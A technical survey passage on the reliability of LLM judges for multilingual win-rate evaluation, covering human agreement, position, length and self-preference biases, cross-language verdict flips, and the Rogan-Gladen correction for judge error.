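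In Marathi, GPT-4's agreement with people on individual pairs was among the lowest of the ten languages, but its ranking of models and theirs had a tau of 0.82, so they put about 91% of model pairs in the same order. In Bengali, agreement was low on both individual pairs and rankings. The tau was 0.66, so GPT-4 reversed roughly 18 of the 105 possible pairs of models.

The high rank correlations are only limited evidence that judges can reliably evaluate preference tuning. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, which was near the bottom in every language, to GPT-4o, and even a mediocre judge can rank models that differ so much. A policy and its baseline would probably be close together in such a ranking, which makes them easier to put in the wrong order.

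Watts and colleagues also looked at pairs in which annotators judged that both answers contained invented facts. People still chose a winner in 53% of these pairs, and GPT-4 did in 87%. If tuning made a policy sound more confident without making it more accurate, such a judge could score the change as an improvement.

### How much do people agree among themselves?

Disagreement between people limits how often a judge model can agree with them. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 65% to 77% of the comparisons that Üstün and colleagues checked, and Wu and colleagues found similar rates for summaries. These rates are not necessarily a ceiling, so a judge with 70% agreement may still have room to improve.

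A judge can agree with people more often than two people agree with each other, because agreement between two people is affected by the errors of both. Suppose each person has probability q of picking the answer that most speakers would prefer, their errors are independent, and there are no ties. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 70% of the time, q is about 0.82, so a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with any one person about 82% of the time. A judge with 70% agreement is only as accurate as one more human annotator.

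GPT-4's kappa of 0.49 in the Indian languages is further below the human figure of 0.54 than it looks. Watts and colleagues compared individual people with one another, but compared GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three people, which is less noisy. Another human annotator compared with that combined verdict should have scored above 0.54.

A judge can also come close to human annotators on one agreement statistic and still get about half of all comparisons wrong. In the *MENLO* data on native-sounding answers in 47 language varieties, people's grades from 1 to 5 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. Like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their best trained judge reached 0.90 and describe it as on a par with human annotators. But a small Llama model with no training as a judge and no detailed rubric reached 0.82, even though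 it got the win, loss or tie right only 49.6% of the time.

### Judging whether an answer sounds native

The *MENLO* judges did much worse by the stricter measure. The test set has 1,766 pairs, and a judge is right if its two grades imply the same win, loss or tie as the human grades, so random guessing would score about a third. Eight untrained judges scored between 37% and 45% when they graded each answer separately, and between 50% and 59% when they were given both answers together. GPT-4.1 improved from 41.7% to 59.2%. Giving judges the other answer helped more than giving them three graded examples. This supports the finding from the Indian languages that judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them one by one.

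Reinforcement learning on human grades raised a larger Llama model's score from 56.3% to 62.6%, the best result in the study. Whitehouse and colleagues do not report how often one person's grades imply the same win, loss or tie as another's, so it is hard to say how much further the models could improve.

Accuracy also depended on what the judge assessed. A small Qwen judge trained the same way was right about 68% of the time on tone and 62% on fluency, but only 39% on local facts.

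Its results also varied widely between languages, from 82% in Turkish to 38% in Bengali. Each variety has only about 38 test pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 8 points. But the Llama judges also scored 77% to 85% in Turkish and 37% to 41% in Bengali, so the difference isn't limited to one judge, though it could still come from the pairs, since all the judges were given the same ones. The Qwen judge scored only 41% in American English, which it must know better than Turkish. Agreement with people probably depends at least as much on how different the two answers are as on how well the judge knows the language.

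### PRIMEAPE: twelve judges in seven languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. The team collected 125 English instructions and translated 20 of them by hand into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of answers per instruction. After the annotators rejected some pairs, 2,205 remained, 1,242 of them in English. For each pair, one annotator chose the better answer or a tie on each of five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each verdict. A second person reviewed the work. Twelve judge models then compared the answers on the same criteria.

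The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time on average. Always giving the commonest label for each language and criterion would have scored 66.0%, which was more than the other eleven judges managed. The two strategies compare very differently from one language to another:

| Language | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commonest label | Human verdicts that were ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
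| English | 1,242 | 59.3% | 65.4% | 58.9% |
| French | 103 | 63.7% | 75.9% | 58.6% |
| Hindi | 200 | 83.1% | 60.7% | 29.1% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 65.6% | 64.1% | 51.5% |
| Spanish | 86 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 49.1% |
| Urdu | 200 | 67.7% | 55.7% | 51.7% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 73.2% | 69.4% | 35.1% |

The baseline is high because people gave ties in 94.6% of the verdicts on safety and 72.4% of those on truthfulness. It also uses the test set's label frequencies, which gives it an unfair advantage. Judges gave far fewer ties, which lowers their accuracy when neither answer is harmful but they still pick one as safer.

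Mikhailov and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies each of the three verdicts and gives them equal weight, however rare they are. Gemini scored 49.4, and a baseline that always picks the most common verdict scored 28.3. The verdict on overall quality is the most similar to the one used in a win-rate test, and only 13.8% of the human verdicts on it were ties. The best judge of overall quality, Qwen3-32B, scored 51.0, and the baseline scored 22.9. These judges predict human preferences better than the baseline, but they are far from reliable.

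The results are weak evidence of which languages the judges know best. Gemini did better in Yoruba than in English, where it was below the baseline, but the English answers mostly came from older models than the answers in other languages did. Annotators' habits probably mattered too. Ties made up 95.1% of the verdicts on naturalness in French but only 2.5% in Hindi. Models write better French than Hindi, which could explain part of that gap, but Hindi and Urdu are closely related, and Urdu annotators still declared a tie on overall quality 33.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Hindi annotators. Only 15 people annotated the seven languages between them, so each language's labels reflect the tastes of a few people. Nearly every pair has only one set of labels, so there is no measure of how much the annotators would have agreed.

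The small number of instructions also limits the precision of the accuracy estimates. In a language with 200 pairs, ten per instruction, an accuracy of 70% on one criterion has a standard error of about 3 points if the pairs are independent. If the judge gets all ten pairs from an instruction right or all ten wrong, the standard error is about 10 points.

Developers have also released stronger models since these twelve, so the scores are most useful as evidence of the kinds of mistakes judges make. Some of the smaller models often failed to produce a readable verdict at all. In Yoruba, Phi-4-mini produced one only 1.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 12.9%. A developer who dropped the unreadable verdicts without reporting it would compute a win rate from a small and probably unusual part of the test set.

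Changing the prompt often changed which judge ranked first. The team tried three versions, and the same judge ranked first under all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. A developer should therefore validate the judge and its prompt together.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

If five judges were each right 70% of the time on a choice between two answers and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 84% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, the majority vote of the five judges with the highest macro-F1 scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini alone. Adding the other seven judges lowered the score to 45.7.

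The judges made many of the same mistakes. The five best had a kappa of 0.46 with one another but only 0.28 with people. They were wrong on 38% of comparisons, but when one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. In 12.8% of the pairs, all five gave the same verdict on overall quality and the annotator gave a different one. Across all the criteria, 57% of unanimous errors occurred when the judges chose a winner and the annotator saw a tie.

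Annotator error may explain some of the gap between the two kappas. A careless human label lowers the judges' agreement with people but doesn't affect their agreement with one another. Some of the judges' unanimous "errors" may be cases where one annotator was wrong, but the data aren't enough to determine how many.

Two judges from the same model family agreed with each other about as much as two from different families, with average kappas of 0.30 and 0.29. A second judge from another company is still useful for checking self-preference, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that either one agrees with people who speak the language.

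### Good reasons for bad verdicts

Developers sometimes read a sample of a judge's explanations to check whether its verdicts are sound. Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether readers could detect wrong verdicts from the explanations. Annotators read 390 explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the answers, and said which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the explanation clearly supported the judge's choice 87% of the time and the human choice only 2% of the time.

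A fluent explanation that fits the verdict therefore doesn't indicate that people would agree with the verdict. The content of the explanations was somewhat more informative. By an automatic measure, explanations of wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the reasons people had given, and explanations of correct verdicts covered 36% to 39%. But measuring this requires human reasons, and anyone who has those also has the human verdicts and can compare the judge's verdicts with them directly.

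Asking judges for explanations didn't reliably improve their verdicts either. When the judge assessed all five criteria at once, explanations raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average, but the gain disappeared when the team excluded the three judges that often gave unreadable verdicts. When the judge assessed each criterion separately, explanations lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 points.

### How biases could inflate a tuned policy's win rate

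Since *PRIMEAPE* has human verdicts on every pair, it can show how far a judge's preference for a position, a length or a model family differs from people's. The position score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, averaged over both orders. The length column in this table shows how much more often judges chose the longer answer than people did, counting ties as half, on overall quality. Both are averages over the twelve judges:

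| Language | Position score, all criteria | Extra preference for longer answers, in points | People's preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.21 | 6.7 | 60.9% |
| French | 0.09 | −6.9 | 78.0% |
| Hindi | 0.07 | −6.4 | 86.7% |
| Norwegian | 0.20 | 9.5 | 58.3% |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 13.4 | 58.4% |
| Urdu | 0.11 | 7.3 | 68.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.08 | −1.1 | 63.9% |

If a script always showed the policy's answer first, a position score of 0.21 in English would add 21 points to the policy's margin, while the 0.07 in Hindi would add only 7. The tuning would then seem to have worked better in English. Random order or an order swap removes this advantage.

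Position scores varied widely between judges around this average. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.48, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B were all within 0.01 of zero, and GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer. Verdicts can be unstable even when the score is near zero. Qwen3-32B changed about 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, but the changes went in both directions. By contrast, GPT-4 kept more than 90% of its verdicts in the Indian languages.

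To measure self-preference, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more a judge favoured a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. In nine of twelve combinations of judge and model, the result was between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's English answers, which would raise a 50% win rate to about 61%. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B marked down its own by 3.2, so a shared family name does not reliably predict favouritism. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness. The team pooled the six languages other than English, so the size of the effect in each is unknown. In the Indian languages, GPT-4 ranked 1.4 places higher on average when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were.

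When a judge compares a tuned policy with the model it was tuned from, self-preference should partly cancel, because both answers come from the same model family. It could return if the preferred answers in the preference data came from the judge's family, because tuning would then make the policy write more like the judge. When the policy is compared with another developer's model, the full bias applies.

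Length is the most likely problem for a tuned policy, because its answers are often longer than the baseline's. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did. On overall quality, judges and people differed by only 0.2 points when the two answers' lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. A policy that doubled the length of its answers without improving them could therefore raise its win rate from 50% to about 59%. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

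Ties show how this happens. When people rated two answers equal in overall quality but a judge chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 69.5% of the time. Suppose speakers would call 40% of the pairs in a contest equal, the judge picks a winner in all of them, and the policy's answer is always longer. At that rate, those pairs would add about 16 points to the policy's margin.

The bias varies by language. Hindi annotators chose the longer answer 86.7% of the time on overall quality, more often than the judges did. This fits the Indian-language study, where people favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. If tuning lengthened a policy's answers equally in Spanish and Hindi, the judges could overstate its gain in Spanish and understate it in Hindi. A difference of up to 20 points between the two win rates might then be unrelated to how speakers rate the answers. The 20-point figure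 is rough, since the Spanish data contain only 86 pairs and the averages include three judges that often gave unreadable verdicts. Even so, the possible distortion is a reason to be careful with a standard length correction. The correction removes the effect of length on the judge's verdicts whether or not speakers share the preference, so it could remove an improvement that Hindi readers want.

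## Does the verdict change when only the language changes?

Translating the texts a judge compares is a cheaper way to test it than recruiting speakers of the language to check its verdicts. A researcher takes the Turkish question about autumn leaves and its two answers, translates all three texts into Korean, and shows the judge the Korean version. Each answer still has the same facts and gaps, so a judge that preferred the first answer in Turkish should prefer it in Korean. If it doesn't, the verdict has flipped. The researcher can also change only the language of the judging instructions, or of one answer, and count flips the same way.

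This test measures consistency, not correctness. A judge that always picked the longer answer would rarely flip, because the longer answer usually stays longer in translation. Frequent flips are still a warning, because the judge can't be right both times unless the translation changed which answer is better.

### Each language as a rater

The share of flipped verdicts is enough to compare two languages. For more than two, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, treating the judge in each language as a separate rater. The formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa. The observed agreement, P, is now the share of language pairs with the same verdict, averaged over all items. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share.

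Suppose a judge marks ten answers as correct or incorrect in Turkish, Dutch and Korean. The three verdicts are the same on eight answers. On each of the other two, one language differs, so only one of the three language pairs agrees. P is then (8 + 2 × ⅓) ÷ 10, or 0.87. If half of all the verdicts are "correct", Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, and kappa is 0.73.

Now suppose the eight answers with unanimous verdicts are all judged "correct", and the other two are judged "correct" in two of the three languages. P is still 0.87. But 28 of the 30 verdicts are "correct", so Pₑ rises to 0.88 and kappa falls to −0.07. The verdicts differ between languages exactly as often as before, but the judge's consistency now looks worse than chance.

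### Why the first kappas were so low

The best-known result in this area has that second pattern. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on reading questions, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. The judges read one answer at a time and either marked it correct or incorrect or graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their detailed results average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

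Judgments were least consistent with English in low-resource languages. On reading questions, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, while on maths it was as low as 0.002 between English and Telugu. Multilingual training didn't clearly help, since Aya Expanse was no more consistent than the general-purpose Qwen2.5. Consistency showed no steady trend as Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, although the larger Aya Expanse was more consistent than the smaller one.

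Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote of three open judges. In ten comparisons, the vote was more consistent than the least consistent judge eight times, but more consistent than the most consistent judge only twice.

All the answers in the study were reference answers, which are supposed to be correct, so a good judge should call nearly all of them correct. Kappa is misleading in this case because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly every verdict is the same. GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of the reading answers correct and had a kappa of only 0.14, but the kappa formula implies that any two languages got the same verdict about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts were less consistent across languages. It called only 65.6% of the summaries correct, which implies that two languages agreed about 79% of the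 time.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) ran into the same problem in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, where kappa fell towards zero on reference answers despite substantial raw agreement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out a related kappa because most of its items have the same expected label. The average kappa of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that judges change most of their verdicts between languages.

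A follow-up with balanced data got very different numbers. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, paired each of 311 exam questions with one right and one wrong answer, in 23 languages. They compared GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each possible verdict instead of writing text:

| Judge | Kappa over 23 languages | Same verdict as in English |
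|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% |

Newer models are only part of the reason. With an even split between "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, GPT-3.5's 96% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.92. These are also exam questions with an answer key, and a judge that can answer them correctly is less likely to change its verdict when the language changes. The weakness in low-resource languages remains, however. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba.

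### A shifted scale can leave the choice unchanged

A win rate depends on choices between two answers, which can vary less across languages than scores for single answers. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had eight judges score the same content in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Yet the judges' accuracy in picking the better of two answers was often above 90%. A shift that applies equally to both answers cancels out when the judge compares them.

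In *MuRating* (2025), GPT-4o assessed 200 pairs of texts translated from English into Arabic and 200 into Spanish. Its choices between two texts were again more consistent across languages than its scores for single texts. So the flips that Fu and Liu counted probably overstate how often a judge would change its choice in a win-rate test.

### The same pairs in English and Chinese

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested choices directly. The pairs came from LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions with two answers each, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. Many of the worse answers were designed to look attractive. GPT-4.1 Mini translated everything into Chinese, and also into the mixture of Chinese and English common in technical writing, with orders to preserve every error. Four judges then compared the answers in both orders. In this table, accuracy counts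 a tie as half right, and the last two columns show how often a verdict changed:

| Judge | Accuracy in English | In Chinese | In mixed text | Changed from English to Chinese | Changed by an order swap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
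| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

All four judges were most accurate in English. Moving to mixed text changed 10.7% to 12.9% of verdicts, about as many as moving to Chinese.

Translating a pair into Chinese changed the verdict 12.7% of the time on average, and swapping the order of the two answers in English changed it 12.1% of the time (last column). Many of the flips may therefore come from close pairs, where any change at all could alter the verdict.

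Yin also had the judges compare the better English answer with its own Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. None of the four judges favoured English, and three declared a tie more than 92% of the time. Claude Haiku declared a tie in 82.3% of cases, picking the Chinese version in 15.0% and the English in 2.6%.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for seven other judges on exam questions in 15 languages. When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer. When the question was in the other answer's language, Aya Expanse still almost always leaned towards the English answer, while M-Prometheus leaned towards the other one. One answer in each pair was right and the other wrong, so a judge that couldn't tell which was right had to choose on some other basis, perhaps language.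 In a win-rate test, such preferences matter only when one model answers in the wrong language, and a script can settle those cases before they reach the judge.

### Changing the language of the instructions

Mehrabi and colleagues varied the judging prompt instead of the content. They combined nine prompting strategies with four open judges, 27 languages and 13 datasets, and collected more than a million scores, mostly for reference answers written by people. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of strategy explained only 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, because a strategy that raised one judge's scores could lower another's.

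Translating the instructions into the language of the answer had the most striking effect. It raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points on the five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya Expanse's scores fell by 2.16 points. Most of Gemma's gain probably came from replacing the basic English prompt, which didn't suit it, rather than from the change of language. With that prompt, Gemma gave the reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29, although the average over all judges and prompts was above 4.5. Its scores were normal under every other strategy. Native speakers had checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so clumsy wording could account for part of the drop in Aya Expanse's scores.

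The comparison with human ratings of translations into African languages is more informative. The correlation between Aya Expanse's scores and the human ratings was 0.33 with English instructions and 0.22 with translated ones. For Gemma, it rose from 0.41 to 0.46 when the instructions were translated. Mehrabi and colleagues also report that asking a judge to reason step by step gave the most uniform scores across languages. But they did not use that strategy on translation, where scores varied most between languages, and its advantage on summaries was slight.

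The language of the instructions made little difference with other judges. Translating them lowered Jev's accuracy on pairs of answers from 67.4% to 67.0% over eight languages. This further supports keeping the instructions in English, which also removes one possible cause of differences between languages. A developer who prefers translated instructions should test them with the judge they plan to use, since a result from Gemma doesn't carry over to Aya Expanse.

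### Equal conditions are not equal content

Researchers can avoid translation by having models write new text in each language under the same conditions. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The settings, such as the industry and the customer's problem, came from the same lists in every language. GPT-5-mini scored 100 conversations per model in each language. The researchers reasoned that if the six models ranked differently in Finnish than in Hungarian, the judge was probably at fault.

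One study reports that rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.70 between languages. For coherence, or whether a conversation makes sense as a whole, tau was near zero, at −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The study concludes that judges can't assess coherence in a new language without calibration.

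Their own average scores don't support that conclusion:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The models rank in nearly the same order in all three languages. Only the top two and the bottom two trade places, and tau calculated from these averages is between 0.8 and 0.9 for every pair of languages. The appendix also describes the coherence ranking as stable between Finnish and Hungarian, which contradicts the main text. The near-zero values may come from an error in the calculation, and they shouldn't count as evidence that judges fail at coherence.

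Even a real change in ranking could have come from either the models or the judge, because the conversations also differed between languages. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.06 for fluency in Estonian and 1.81 in Finnish. The model may write worse Estonian, or the judge may be stricter about Estonian, and the study's design gives no way to distinguish these explanations. Chung and Freienthal had three native speakers rate 100 Estonian conversations, but they had no ratings from Finnish or Hungarian speakers to compare with these.

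### Labels made by damaging good answers

Consistency tests can't detect a judge that makes the same mistake in every language. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) creates labels without human annotators by damaging good answers. A script drops sentences, shuffles them, changes numbers, deletes names or repeats sentences as padding. The original should win every comparison with its damaged copy, so the test measures accuracy as well as consistency. The padded copies also reveal length bias, because they are worse than the originals but longer.

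The published test used only ten reference answers per language and one judge, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model compressed to run on a laptop. The judge picked the original 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. It gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of the pairs in English and 48% in Swahili. Each figure is based on 200 verdicts but only ten texts, so a few unusual Swahili answers could have produced the gap.

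The damage may also differ between languages, because the script finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. A judge that fails this test is unfit for use in that language, but one that passes might still be poor at close comparisons, because a missing sentence or a wrong number is a much cruder fault than those that usually separate a policy from its baseline.

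### When a flip is the right verdict

A changed verdict can be correct. An English answer that wins because of a pun may deserve to lose in Chinese, where the pun is lost. A translator may also correct errors in the worse answer despite instructions to keep them. The native speakers who checked M-RewardBench disagreed at first with some of the English labels, mostly over safety.

Yin checked automatically for translation problems, such as changed numbers, and flagged 19 of the 419 items. Without those items, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still flipped, so obvious translation faults explain few of the flips. But no bilingual reader checked whether the better answer was still better after translation. That check would only need to cover the items whose verdicts flipped.

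Zhou, Luo and colleagues used professionally translated exam questions, which are less open to this objection because a right answer normally stays right in any language. Their judges were still more accurate in European languages than in Asian ones, and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the judges did little better than guessing. The gaps between languages were smallest in maths and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology and business.

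Translation has a further drawback when testing a preference-tuned model. The translator writes both Turkish texts, so any difference between the policy's Turkish and the baseline's disappears. If tuning mainly made the policy more fluent, a translation test would miss the improvement that the judge needs to assess.

### Do the flips lean towards one model?

Random flips, like a judge's other random errors, shrink a lead without reversing it, but flips that mostly favor one model can reverse it. Suppose a policy beats its baseline on 120 of 200 English questions and loses the other 80. After translation into Turkish, 24 verdicts change, a flip rate of 12%. If each verdict was equally likely to change, about 14 wins become losses and 10 losses become wins. The score is then 116 to 84, and the lead shrinks from 20 points to 16. If all 24 changed verdicts were wins, the flip rate is the same,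 but the score is 96 to 104 and the policy appears worse than its baseline.

A developer can check whether the changed verdicts favor one side by counting them in each direction. If 20 or more of the 24 went against the policy, chance would be a poor explanation, since that would happen only about once in 75 times.

The significance tests in Yin's study don't settle this question. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published percentages imply that about 85 verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese and only 33 from wrong to right. That gap is too large if the Chinese verdicts are as accurate as the English ones and differ only in their random errors. But if a judge is right 78% of the time, reversing 118 of its verdicts at random would turn about 92 from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, which is even more lopsided. The other three judges' changes were also less one-sided than random reversals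 would have been, so extra noise in Chinese is enough to explain all four results.

Jev's errors are better evidence of a lean, in this case towards accepting answers. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 1.4% went from wrong to right. Noise alone could produce that difference, but it should have affected right and wrong answers about equally, since the test had as many of each. Instead, Jev newly accepted a wrong answer in 8.3% of cases and newly rejected a right one in only about 2%. Qwen leaned the other way, and its errors were mostly rejections of right answers. Liu and colleagues measured this on single answers. When a judge compares two answers, excess leniency towards both would partly cancel out.

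None of these studies compared a tuned policy with its baseline, so they can't show how often flips favour one of the two. If flips do favour one, the most likely cause is a bias that differs between languages, such as the preference for longer answers, which was stronger than people's in Spanish and weaker in Hindi. Translating the pairs and counting how many flips favour each model would reveal some of these biases, and comparing the lengths of the winning answers in each language would help identify the cause.

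Even a judge with no lean makes a policy's win rates hard to compare across languages if it is noisier in one of them, as URM is in Spanish and Hebrew. For GPT-4.1 Mini on LLMBar, the effect would be small, since a true lead of 20 points would show up as about 11.5 points in English and 9 in Chinese. The effect would be much larger for a judge that is close to guessing in Yoruba. Swapping the order of the answers is an early check for this problem that needs no translation. If many more verdicts change in Yoruba than in English, the judge is probably noisier in Yoruba, and a smaller lead there is weak evidence that the policy improved less.

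## How can a win rate be corrected for the judge's errors in each language?

Speakers of a language first label some of the answer pairs that the judge has compared, and these pairs form a calibration set. An evaluator then compares the two sets of verdicts to find how often the judge is wrong and which model its mistakes favour, and uses this to correct the win rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the basic method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

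### Two error rates instead of one accuracy

We assume for now that people and the judge always choose one of the two answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a judge by its sensitivity, q₁, and its specificity, q₀. For a win rate, q₁ is the probability that the judge picks the policy's answer when people prefer it, and q₀ is the probability that the judge picks the baseline's answer when people prefer that one.

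Let θ be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the policy. The judge can award the policy a win in two ways. It can be right about an answer that people prefer, which happens on a share θq₁ of the prompts, or wrong about one that they don't, which happens on a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The expected judged win rate is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose the policy's true win rate is 60% in both Dutch and Turkish, so people prefer its answer on 120 of 200 prompts in each language. In Dutch, the judge is right 85% of the time, whichever answer is better. It correctly gives the policy 102 wins and wrongly gives it another 12, for a win rate of 57%. In Turkish, the judge is right only 65% of the time. It correctly gives the policy 78 wins and wrongly gives it another 28, for a win rate of 53%, which is lower than in Dutch only because the judge makes more errors.

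In this example the judge's errors only shrink the lead, because q₁ and q₀ are equal. If they differ, the errors can create a lead. Suppose the policy is exactly as good as its baseline but writes longer answers, which the judge favours, so that q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.5. Out of 200 prompts, the policy gets 90 wins on the 100 where people prefer it and 50 on the 100 where they don't, so its judged win rate is 70%. Even a policy that people prefer only 40% of the time would appear to win 66%. This judge overstates every true win rate below 83%.

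The judge is right on 70% of these prompts. A judge with the same accuracy but balanced errors would have reported the correct win rate of 50%, so the problem can't be detected from a single accuracy figure.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The formula for p can be solved for the true win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The numerator is p − (1 − q₀), where 1 − q₀ is the win rate that the judge would give a policy whose answers people never preferred. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is how much higher the judged win rate would be if people always preferred the policy's answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction gives 0.42 ÷ 0.70 for Dutch and 0.18 ÷ 0.30 for Turkish, both 60%. For the judge that favours long answers, it gives 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 50%.

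In practice, the evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues tested the correction this way on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest to check the results. For all six models, the corrected win rates were closer on average to the human win rates than the uncorrected ones were. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

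The correction did not always improve the ranking of the six models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never reproduced the exact human ranking in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected ones did in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates reproduced it in 86 splits, and correction lowered this to 46. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, correction raised the number from 61 to 75. Correcting a small bias can therefore make the ranking worse if the estimates of the judge's error rates are noisy.

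### How much precision the correction costs

The variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where n is the number of test prompts, m₁ the number of calibration pairs on which people prefer the policy, and m₀ the number on which they prefer the baseline. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the judged win rate. The other two come from estimating q₀ and q₁. Dividing by the square of J roughly doubles the variance in the Dutch example and multiplies it by 11 in the Turkish one.

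With 50 calibration pairs of each kind and a true win rate of 60%, the 95% margins of error in either direction are:

| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of pair | Judged win rate | Margin with 200 test prompts | Margin with unlimited test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 53% | 39 points | 32 points |
| 85% | 57% | 14 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 58% | 11 points | 7 points |
| 95% | 59% | 9 points | 5 points |

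An evaluator could instead ignore the judge and have people label 100 random pairs. The margin of error would be just under 10 points, which is smaller than that of the corrected result from the 85% judge with 200 prompts, and far smaller than that from the 65% judge. This comparison slightly favours the judge, since nobody knows which answer people prefer until they have labelled the pair, and finding 50 pairs on which they prefer the baseline would take about 125 labels.

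Lee and colleagues work out when a judge saves human labels under this method. Even with unlimited test prompts, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of pair must be right more than about 85.4% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time saves labels if the true win rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where they estimated GPT-4's win rate, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A policy and its starting model are usually hard for a judge to compare because their answers are so alike.

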